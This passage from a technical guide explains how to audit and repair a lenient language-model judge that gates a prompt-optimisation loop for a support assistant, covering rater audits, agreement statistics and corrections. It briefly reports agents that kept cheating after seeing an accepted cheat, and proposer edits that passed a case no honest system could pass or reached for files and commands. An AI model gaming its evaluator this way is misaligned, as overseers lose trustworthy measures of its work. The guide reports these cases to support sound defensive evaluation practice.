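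The ten rounds of copies, five reversals and 30 damaged prompts add up to 45 rounds, fewer than the 60 in the original run. A team short of time can start with the replaced judge, the copies and one reversal, which together take 13 rounds.

### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

A judge that fails these tests has a fault, but it may pass them and still miss the errors that matter, because planted faults tend to be cruder than real ones. KC's method, for example, shortens answers, changes numbers, removes names or repeats sentences. KC uses these changes because they make an answer clearly worse, and notes that they leave out subtler problems such as slight factual errors and invented claims that read fluently.

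In Mohammadi's tests, the judge that checked every step caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. Mohammadi then let a language model handle 60 support cases itself, and a rule-based checker found that it had stopped too early in 13. In a later run, the judge flagged only 6 of those 13. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a solution, a pattern the fault-planting program never produced. The exact rate may not carry over to other systems, because there were only 13 cases and the same model was both agent and judge.

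An optimisation loop makes this problem worse because it keeps the faults the judge misses. The list of planted faults should therefore include mistakes from the proposer's own rewrites, especially those the proposer often makes and the judge often accepts. The team can also plant errors that staff have corrected in real replies, such as an outdated refund period in an otherwise helpful answer.

Even a varied list covers only cases where the team already knows which version is better. Most rewritten prompts improve some replies and worsen others. One might lead to clearer delivery advice but colder replies to customers who complain, and these tests can't show whether the judge weighs those effects as customers would.

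## Comparing the judge with human raters

The team has to ask people whether clearer delivery advice makes up for colder replies to complaints, because the answer depends on what the company and its customers want. The raters don't need to grade everything, but they must not know what the judge decided.

### How to run the audit

The team first picks which candidates to audit. Auditing only accepted candidates would show how many adopted changes were real improvements, but measuring the judge's true positive and true negative rates (TPR and TNR) also requires rejected ones. The sample should cover the whole run, because a proposer that started with easy improvements may have run out of them by the end. The support loop tried only 60 candidates, so the team can audit them all.

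In a longer run, a team would probably audit every rejection but only a sample of the acceptances, so it must weight the results. Suppose a loop accepted 580 of 600 candidates, and raters examine all 20 rejections and 40 of the acceptances. They find that 19 of the rejected candidates and 25 of the accepted ones were no better than their incumbents. The raw counts give a TNR of 19/44, or 43%. But each sampled acceptance represents 14.5 in the run, so the judge accepted about 363 candidates that were no better than their incumbents, and its TNR was about 19/382, or 5%.

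Next, each candidate and the incumbent it faced answer the same messages from an audit set. Raters see the two replies side by side in random order, without version numbers, the proposer's notes or the judge's marks, which would influence them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that when raters disagreed with GPT-4 and were shown its judgment, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The paper suggests that GPT-4 could therefore help people judge better, but in an audit this influence would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

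At least two people should rate each pair independently, using the judge's criteria. If the judge scores accuracy and tone while the raters only say which reply they like, their verdicts may differ because the criteria differ. The judge's criteria may also be incomplete, so it helps to ask raters a separate question, such as whether they would send the reply to a customer. Raters should be able to answer "no difference", and a third person can settle disagreements between raters.

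A candidate counts as better if it wins on more messages than it loses. With few messages, this verdict is unreliable for small edits. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% comes out ahead 75% of the time on 11 messages and 89% of the time on 35. Even with 11 messages, two raters judging 60 candidates must make 1,320 comparisons, which takes about 22 hours at a minute each.

The evaluation group METR ran a similar audit on code, reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted years earlier. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

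The maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that their own projects had adopted. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that inconsistency among reviewers would not count against the models. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of those rejections concerned code quality, which the tests did not check, so the gap between the maintainers and the tests partly reflects different criteria.

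METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. Most of the tests' errors therefore seem to have been wrong approvals, although with so few cases the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as 19%. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their patches after a review.

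### What the raters find

Suppose the support team's two raters agree on 48 of the 60 candidates, calling 17 better and 31 no better. A third rater decides that 5 of the 12 disputed candidates are better, which brings the total to 22 real improvements. The judge accepted all 22 and 36 of the other 38.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: better | 22 | 0 | 22 |
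| Raters: no better | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Total | 58 | 2 | 60 |

The judge accepted all of the real changes (a TPR of 100%) but rejected only 5% of the others (a TNR of 5%). Of the 58 changes it accepted, 38% are real, compared with 37% of all 60 candidates. Its accuracy is 40%, while a program that rejected every change would have been right 63% of the time.

For new candidates, 2 rejections out of 38 are compatible with a TNR anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

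The order of the improvements also matters. If 15 of the 22 were among the first 20 candidates, then 75% of the proposer's early changes were improvements, compared with 18% of its later ones, while the judge kept accepting nearly everything. The team could then keep many of the early changes and focus its checks on the later ones.

Recording ties separates useless changes from harmful ones. Suppose 14 of the 38 were ties and the judge accepted all of them. Its accepted changes would then be 22 that helped, 14 that made no difference and 22 that did harm. Leaving the ties out of the table would raise the judge's accuracy from 40% to 52% and its TNR from 5% to 8%, even though its verdicts had not changed.

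### Which agreement statistics repeat each other

Teams often report the comparison as a single number, and several common choices hide leniency. One is F1, which combines the TPR with the share of acceptances that are correct. With TP for correct acceptances, FP for false accepts and FN for missed improvements,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

For the support judge this is 44/80, or 0.55. The formula leaves out correct rejections altogether.

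Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with p_e, the agreement expected if the judge had handed out the same number of acceptances at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is 0.40 and p_e is 0.376, so kappa is 0.04, which means the judge agreed with the human raters barely more often than expected by chance. The two raters' kappa with each other was 0.58, so people could apply the criteria fairly consistently.

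Kappa is most useful when good items are common. If 80 of 100 replies are good, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. Its kappa is 0, because agreement expected by chance is also 0.80.

A long list of other statistics would add little. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and worked out which of the reported measures are independent. For yes-or-no verdicts, five of them give the same number: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations (the last in its tie-corrected form), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's, for example, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, and ranking two values only relabels them. A paper that reports three of these measures for such verdicts therefore has only one piece of evidence. The measures do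 differ on a ten-point scale.

Kappa adds information to phi. The two have the same numerator, but kappa is closer to zero when the judge and the raters accept at different rates. The support judge accepted 97% of candidates and the raters accepted 37%, so its kappa is only 0.04, compared with a phi of 0.14.

Neither measure shows whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. As Rao and Callison-Burch point out, swapping the counts of false accepts and missed improvements leaves accuracy, F1, kappa and phi unchanged. The table applies that swap to the support judge, which turns it into a very strict judge rating 58 good candidates and 2 bad ones.

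| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | Phi | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support judge | 40% | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 100% | 5% |
| Strict judge with the errors swapped | 40% | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 38% | 100% |
| Judge that accepts everything, 80% of items good | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | undefined | 100% | 0% |

The strict judge rejects good proposals and the support judge accepts bad ones, so they need opposite corrections. Only the last two columns show this difference.

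Kappa also depends on the share of good items in the set. A judge with a TPR and TNR of 90% has a kappa of 0.80 when half the items are good, but 0.43 when 95% are. A low kappa on a set with few bad items therefore doesn't prove that the judge is poor, so the team should report the full two-by-two table.

The margin of error for any statistic depends on the number of independent cases. The support raters' 1,320 comparisons cover only 60 candidates, and a misleading sentence in one prompt can affect all 11 of its replies. For such data, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole groups, in this case candidates. Drawing individual comparisons instead would make the result look more certain than it is.

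### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues have published the largest comparison of judges with reference labels. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of answers labeled with experts' preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

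On MT-Bench, the judges matched the experts on 79 to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth to twentieth, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of these changes mean little because the MT-Bench kappas are so close that tiny differences alter the ranking. But Llama's kappa of 0.28 on JudgeBench is low regardless of rank.

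When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, two judges each gave almost the same verdicts as before, with reliabilities above 0.95, but strongly favoured one position. One was the small Qwen model described earlier. The other, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favoured position in about 62% of verdicts.

They recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar chance-corrected statistic, as the main result.
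2. Show each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, without reusing stored answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

These checks would catch an erratic or position-biased judge, but they don't include measuring the TPR and TNR, so they might not reveal that a judge is lenient. Public benchmarks also contain none of the company's refund questions. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and some judges might do better with it on.

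### How ties turn 85% into 0.48

Norman and colleagues conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. They assume three equally common answers (first, second and tie), which lowers chance agreement to a third and raises kappa to 0.78.

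Ties explain the rest of the gap between the two figures. The 85% covers only pairs on which the experts preferred one answer, while the kappa apparently covers all pairs. If the experts called 19% of pairs ties and the judge called none, its 85% agreement on the other pairs would be 69% agreement overall, with a kappa of 0.48. Chance correction alone lowers the figure from 0.85 to 0.70, and counting the ties lowers it to 0.48.

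Judges seem reluctant to call ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single questions, and describes identifying ties as a significant weakness. RewardBench provides a check because it has no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with its labels on 95.6% of pairs, which would give a kappa of 0.91 if the two answers were equally common. The reported kappa is 0.90.

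The original MT-Bench study shows the same effect. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included, which correspond to kappas of roughly 0.70 and 0.49. The experts agreed with one another on 81% and 63%, or roughly 0.62 and 0.45. A kappa of 0.48 on this benchmark is thus about as high as one expert achieves with another, and it reflects the difficulty of agreeing on these preferences more than any fault in the judge.

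### When several ratings are defensible

Human raters sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, but often both ratings are reasonable. One rater may pass a long, sympathetic reply to a complaint, while another may fail it for taking four sentences to reach the refund. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) studies cases where a single rater could defend more than one rating. If the form allows only one answer in such cases, people and models may choose differently.

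Forcing raters to pass or fail ambiguous replies can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 60 of 100 replies have a clear verdict and the other 40 could reasonably pass or fail. When forced to choose, people pass 32 of those 40. Judge A gets all 60 clear cases right but fails every borderline reply, so it agrees with people on 68 of the 100. Judge B gets 10 clear cases wrong but passes every borderline reply, so it agrees on 82. The team would choose Judge B, even though it made 10 clear errors and Judge A differed from people only on replies that could reasonably fail.

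Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with the equation

O = F(Eθ).

Here θ is the distribution of the sets of answers that raters would endorse after careful thought, such as "pass", "fail" or "either". The matrix E describes slips of attention, and F describes how raters pick one answer from a set. The team observes only O, the final choices. The same O can come from raters who disagree or from raters who all think either answer is acceptable.

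The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the usual forced-choice method selected judges that performed 31% worse than those selected by letting raters mark every reasonable answer. The support team can apply this by adding an "either is acceptable" option and counting the judge as wrong only when its answer is outside the raters' set.

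This would not justify relying on the support judge if its 36 false accepts include prompts that misstate the refund period. The company's policy states that period, so a rater who passed such a reply made a mistake. The team should therefore examine disagreements about facts separately from disagreements about tone.

### Whether the judge can replace a rater

People disagree, so it is fairer to check whether the judge agrees with the raters as well as they agree with one another than to expect perfect agreement. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

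The test leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it checks whether the judge or the omitted person agreed better with the others. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge did at least as well, and ρ_person the share on which the person did. The judge beats that person if the data show that

ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. After a correction for testing several people, the judge passes if it beats at least half of them. With three raters, that means two. On nine of ten data sets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of instructions.

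A judge that accepts everything can pass this test too, if bad items are rare. Suppose 90% of replies are good and each of three raters is right 95% of the time. The judge does worse than the omitted rater on most of the bad replies, but better on some of the good ones that the rater wrongly failed. On average, ρ_person exceeds ρ_judge by only 0.045, so with an allowance of 0.15 and 100 items, the judge would usually pass. The support team would need either the modified version that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels or a sample with more bad replies.

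The newer *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by correcting for chance. It also drops the requirement that the same people rate every item, which 11 of its 20 data sets did not meet. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human ratings for each. It measures agreement among those ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. It then replaces one human rating per item with the judge's and measures agreement again.

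By default, the judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For the three raters above, alpha is about 0.61, so the 10% limit lets it fall to about 0.57. Replacing one of them with a judge that accepts everything would lower alpha to 0.26, so the judge would clearly fail.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set (35%), and in 47% with the best instructions for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then hardly any shared opinion for the judge to match. The results depended mainly on the task, so a judge's pass on one company's support messages is weak evidence that it would pass on another's.

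### Correcting the judge's acceptance rate

Once a team knows the judge's error rates, it can use the formula given earlier to estimate how many unaudited items are good:

q = (A + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. There, A is the share of replies the judge approves, and q is the share that people would approve.

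METR's adjustment is the special case in which reviewers never accept a bad patch, so TNR is 1 and the formula becomes A/TPR. Dividing by 0.68 therefore assumes that the maintainers' only mistakes were rejecting good patches. If they also accepted some bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high.

For the 60 audited support candidates, the formula only returns the 22 improvements already counted. If the loop then accepts 580 of another 600 candidates and nobody audits them, the formula again estimates that 37% are improvements. That estimate is almost worthless with a judge this lenient. If the judge had rejected one more of the 38 bad candidates in the audit, the estimate would have been 58%, and if it had rejected one fewer, the estimate would have been −27%.

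The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, causes this instability. It measures how much more often the judge accepts a good item than a bad one. For the support judge it is 0.05, so any error in the numerator grows nineteenfold. For a judge that accepts everything, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. Its acceptance rate would be 100% whether the candidates were all good or all bad.

Lee and colleagues attach a margin of error that covers both the new items and the audit. With n new items, m₁ good items in the audit and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

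[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − q)²·TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + q²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)².

Their full method also adds a few imaginary observations to each count, so that a perfect score on 22 candidates isn't treated as certainty. For the 600 new support candidates, it gives a 95% interval of 0 to 100%.

The correction works much better for a moderately good judge. With a TPR of 90%, a TNR of 70% and an acceptance rate of 50%, the corrected improvement rate is 33%. If the TPR and TNR were measured on 100 good and 100 bad candidates, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Auditing 150 bad and 50 good candidates instead would narrow it slightly, because most of the uncertainty here comes from the TNR. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind before choosing the split.

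### Starting from the human ratings instead

Prediction-powered inference is safer with a weak judge because it starts from the human ratings and uses the judge only to adjust them. In a version called PPI++, the estimate is

human pass rate on the labelled items + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other items − judge's pass rate on the labelled items).

The weight λ depends on how well the judge separates good from bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that λ shrinks to zero as TPR + TNR − 1 does. At zero, the estimate relies only on the human ratings.

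Suppose staff rate 100 of the assistant's replies and pass 62. The judge passes 90 of the same 100, including 29 of the 38 that staff failed. It also passes 92% of 10,000 other replies. PPI++ sets λ at about 0.58 and estimates that 63% of replies are good. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 71%, because it scales the judge's two-point rise, from 90% to 92%, up to nine points. With this judge, PPI++ makes the 100 human ratings about as informative as 115. With a judge whose TPR and TNR were both 90%, they would be about as informative as 270.

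The two methods give different results because they make different assumptions. PPI++ treats the rated replies as a random sample of all the replies, so it attributes much of the two-point rise to chance. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows for a larger share of good replies among the others, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both groups. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and show that the alternatives can be biased when the share of good replies changes.

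Fiedler shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's TPR + TNR − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

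The Rogan–Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, made the mistake worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. PPI++, using separate human ratings for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate was 14.9 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that missed the true difference. On mathematics questions, where the judge did better and the models were almost tied, the Rogan–Gladen correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, while PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

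A support team can't reliably correct the latest prompt's score using judge error rates measured on replies from the original prompt, because optimisation tends to raise the judge's error rate on new replies. To measure the real gain, the team needs human ratings of replies under both prompts. With 200 rated replies from each and pass rates near 60%, the team could estimate the difference to within about 10 percentage points from the human ratings alone.

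## Repairing the judge and rechecking accepted gains

The support team's audit found that the judge had rejected only 2 of the 38 candidates that were no better than their incumbents. The team should now pause all acceptances, because each one changes the prompt that later candidates are compared against. The proposer can keep writing drafts to be evaluated once the judge is repaired. If raters saw the latest prompt misstate the refund policy, the team should restore the original prompt the same day.

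The team also needs to keep every version of the prompt, the replies each one produced, the judge's raw verdicts, and the judge's instructions and model version. Without these, it can't find out which changes did harm. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that undoing a change also means restoring whatever was derived from it, such as indexes and presets. For example, a support assistant might still be using sample replies written under a bad prompt after the prompt itself has been reverted.

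When an audit reverses the acceptance of a prompt, hiding that prompt from the history the proposer reads is safer than marking it as a mistake. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw an accepted cheat still cheated, even when a note explained that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

If the harness counts unreadable verdicts as wins, a programmer can easily correct the code. A lenient judge is harder to fix. An obvious remedy is stricter instructions, which Wahi tried with the judge that rates code from 1 to 5. After each change, Wahi compared the judge's ratings with the reference ratings for 54 code directories.

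| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on scores for code that never releases memory | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
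| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

None of the four rewrites in rounds 2 to 5 produced more exact matches than the original rubric. Round 6 left the rubric's wording alone and only moved the reasons ahead of the score. A language model writes its text in sequence, so reasons written after the score can only justify it.

The improvement is small, at three more directories than the original and five more than round 5. Even if those five had all changed from wrong to right and none the other way, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. The drop in average error, from 0.72 to 0.57, is some further evidence that the improvement is real.

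Part of the improvement may also be closer agreement with another model, since people supplied only 15 of the 54 reference ratings.

The same problem makes it harder to interpret the drop mentioned earlier, from 80% agreement on the 15 directories used to tune the judge to 52% on all 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39 ratings, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is plausible, but the source of the ratings apparently also changed from humans to a model, which may explain some of the drop.

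### Other repairs and their evidence

Asking a judge for its reasons before its score does not always help. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a language model to score short continuations of text, and the model's scores agreed better with people's when the score came before the explanation. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, compared six versions of the grading instructions for answers to medical questions. Grades from the official version, which asks for an explanation first, agreed least with physicians' grades. That version also differed from the others in wording, so the order may not be the cause. A support team can test both orders on its own judge, using replies that staff have already rated.

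Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether clearer instructions bring judges closer to people. Five current models graded news summaries, medical answers and conversations. For each task, Han and Kim found the clauses in the instructions on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a chance-corrected scale, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two tasks, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement set in advance. A team that rewrites its rubric until several judges agree may therefore bring them no closer to human experts.

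The evidence for giving the judge examples is better. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric raised agreement with people, although the effect depended on the subject and the model. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges improved when they could see human-rated examples while scoring, but rescaling their scores afterwards did not produce the same benefit. Rescaling can't repair a gate in any case, because taking a point off every score makes the judge look stricter but leaves the same prompt ahead.

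For the support judge, one useful example would be a friendly reply that falsely promises a refund, shown with the low mark staff gave it. The team must then test the repaired judge on other cases. It could use half of its 60 audited candidates for the repair and the other half, with about 19 bad candidates and 11 good ones, for the test. If the new judge rejects 17 of the 19, its measured TNR is 89%, but the true rate could be from about 67% to 99%. A fresh set of planted faults can narrow that range for the kinds of fault they cover. The 11 good candidates will show whether the judge is simply rejecting more candidates, good and bad alike.

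### Why judged gains don't add up to the total

With a working judge or a panel of raters, the team can find out how much of the rise from 6.1 to 8.7 was real. Grading each accepted change again and adding up the gains will probably give too high a total.

The winner's curse is one reason accepted gains are overestimated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that the overestimate is largest when measurements are noisy and true effects are small, as in a loop that makes tiny edits. Suppose each candidate is really 0.045 points better than its incumbent, and chance moves each prompt's mean score by about 0.25 points, as in the earlier example. Among candidates that win a fresh comparison, the average apparent lead is 0.30 points. Ten such acceptances would add up to 3 points of judged gain but only 0.45 points of real gain.

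Leaving out the failures also inflates the sum. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen (2018) studied this in A/B testing, where companies add up the effects of only their significant experiments. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a loop rewrote a coding agent's memory, its tools, its system prompt and the code that runs between its steps. Together the changes raised the agent's success rate on 89 tasks by 7.3 percentage points. The researchers then added each rewritten part to the original agent by itself. Three parts raised the rate, by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, for a total of 11.1. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3 points, which brings the sum for all four to 8.8. That sum exceeds the combined gain by 1.5 points, or little more than one task, so this result is only weak evidence that the parts interfered with one another.

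*HarnessX* (2026) has stronger evidence of interference, from a system much like the support loop. The system rewrote the instructions and software around agents, and one of its tests involved customer conversations for a telecoms company. In five consecutive rounds, a new reminder passed the gate and the loop added it to the agent's rules. Compliance with company policy rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then slipped to 94.7% by round 6 as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder also passed the gate and lowered compliance to 80.7%.

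The gate missed the damage because it gave the agent two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. If the agent's chance of success on a single attempt falls from 90% to 70%, its chance of solving the task in two attempts falls only from 99% to 91%. Small losses like this can accumulate over many edits without any single edit failing the test. The loop recovered by round 9, after it replaced the accumulated reminders with a different kind of change. Another run, on research questions, never rose above its starting score of 73.8% and ended at 49.5%.

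### Finding the last version that holds up

The support team therefore has to measure the total gain by comparing the original prompt directly with the latest one. The comparison should use messages that were not used in the loop, because gains often fail to carry over. *TransHarness* (2026) compares several methods for improving coding agents automatically. One gained 2.0 points on the tasks it was developed on but lost 4.1 points on another benchmark. A second method fixed failures in 13.3% of its paired runs but caused new failures in 13.0%, for a net gain of 0.3 points. The team should therefore also count the messages on which the latest prompt does worse than the original.

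The same test should include a few versions from the middle of the run. Suppose raters pass 60% of replies under the original prompt, 72% under the version in use after candidate 20, and 61% under the latest one, with 300 replies for each. The margin of error for a difference between two versions is about 8 points, so the middle version is clearly better than both others. The latest prompt may be no better than the original, even though the judge gave it 8.7. The team should go back to the middle version. If it picked that version as the best of many, it should confirm the result on new messages.

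Rolling back also discards good changes. In the earlier audit, 7 of the 22 real improvements came after candidate 20. The team can add those seven to the restored prompt as a block and test the result once. A block takes fewer messages to test than a single edit because its effect is larger. If the effects of ten equal improvements add up, detecting them together takes about a hundredth as many messages as detecting one alone.

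Several good edits in a block can mask a harmful one, so the team should split any block that shows no gain in half and test each half. This finds a single harmful edit among 16 in four steps, provided that the edit does harm by itself. If it does harm only in combination with another edit, the team may have to remove edits from the full prompt one at a time. Testing an edit alone on the original prompt can also make a useful edit look harmful. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the system prompt that lowered the score by itself contained instructions that relied on the other three parts.

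The proposer's predictions are a poor guide to which tasks to recheck. The loop in *Agentic Harness Engineering* had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. It predicted 51% of the fixes but only 11% of the breakages, about twice as many breakages as random guessing would have caught.

### Checks that the judge can't overrule

A repaired judge will still make mistakes, so the team should also reduce how much depends on its verdict. Wahi lets mechanical checks overrule the judge and ensures that no part of the system can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, another writes the edit, and a third reviews the text. None of them can open files or run tests, so a coordinating agent with access to the files runs the tests and applies the edit.

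A program checks each edit before the reviewing model sees it, and the reviewer can't reverse a rejection. The program rejects any edit that adds more than one example, tells the assistant to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. It also normally rejects edits that change more than two instructions. An edit that passes both the program and the reviewer goes into the prompt, and the system removes it if the pass rate falls.

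Over about 50 rounds on ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the assistant to use files or commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the scoring rubric | 1 |
| System passed a case that no honest system could pass | 1 |

The reviewing model had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that took it from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those six had also passed the mechanical checks, and only running the changed system revealed the drops. Some of the other rejections may not have prevented any harm. The two edits rejected for having too many examples apparently followed the proposer's own instructions, which allowed three examples where the check allowed one. A few of the six drops could also have been noise, because Wahi's test suites are small.

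In the support loop, the lenient judge also marks the replies, so the team needs to run the changed prompt and check its replies without the judge. A short program could look for any refund period in a reply and compare it with the company's policy, and another could flag promises that only a manager may make. The loop would reject a prompt whose replies failed either check, however high its marks. These programs would still miss a promise worded in an unexpected way.

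For suites with at least 20 cases, Wahi also sets some aside at the start of each run and never shows them to the models that write or review edits. The system reports only the overall pass rate on those cases, and it raises a warning if that rate fails to rise when the rate on the other cases does. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. Most of the other suites were too small to hold any cases back. The rest held back only four to eight, enough to reveal a collapse but not a slow decline.

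### What a strict gate throws away

A team that has just found 36 false accepts will want a much stricter gate, and it can easily go too far. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how much proof a gate needs. Let Z be the current version's failure rate. Let L be the candidate's gain on the tasks that the current version fails, averaged over all tasks, and let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks that it handles well. Then

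overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)·D.

If the support assistant fails on 38% of messages and a new prompt changes its success rate on the others by 0.10 on average, L has to exceed 0.062 to guarantee an improvement, which means the prompt would have to fix about 16% of the failures. This rule is cautious because it treats every change on the other messages as a loss, even though some will be gains. Cai and colleagues also give a version that counts only the measured losses, which can approve improvements that the cautious rule would reject.

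Their experiment shows how much a careful gate can miss. A language model wrote 288 modifications to a system that solves data-science programming problems from the DS-1000 benchmark. The gate could adopt at most one modification from each of 72 groups of four. The gate tested them on 48 problems and required confidence that L was at least 0.05 and that losses on working problems were no more than 50%. The researchers then ran the current system and every valid modification three times on 56 other problems.

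| How the model wrote the modifications | Met the target on the other problems | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37 of 96 | 2 |
| Revised without knowing which answers were right | 25 of 96 | 0 |
| Revised with that knowledge | 33 of 96 | 0 |

Both adopted modifications met the target, so the gate made no false accepts by that measure. But 45 of the 72 groups had at least one modification that met the target, and the gate adopted a modification from only two groups. Some of the 95 modifications that met the target probably did so by luck. Meeting it also does not guarantee an overall gain, because losses on working problems could outweigh the improvement.

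One rejected modification was almost certainly better. In the later runs, it succeeded 89 times out of 168, compared with 56 for the current system. On the gate's 48 problems, it had solved seven that the current system failed, or 14.6%. After allowing for chance, the lower bound on that share was 3.8%, just short of the required 5%. With twice as many problems and the same share of new successes, the modification would have met that requirement.

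More test cases can therefore recover some of what a strict gate loses, but the number needed rises as the system improves. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, halving the distance from a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of runs needed to confirm an improvement.

Hu and Tang also found reason for caution, since stricter rules did not reliably produce better prompts in their experiments. In *SAGE*, by contrast, the stricter gate produced the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, beating the greedy rule by an average of 8.7 points. About 6.2 of those points came from comparing the two versions case by case and 2.5 from adding a statistical test. The gains were largest where the greedy rule did the most damage. On one set of office tasks, an edit that the greedy rule accepted could break about 40% of the cases that had worked. These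 results suggest that a team should first make its gate count the cases an edit breaks, and only then require stronger statistical evidence.

### Weighing a false accept against a false reject

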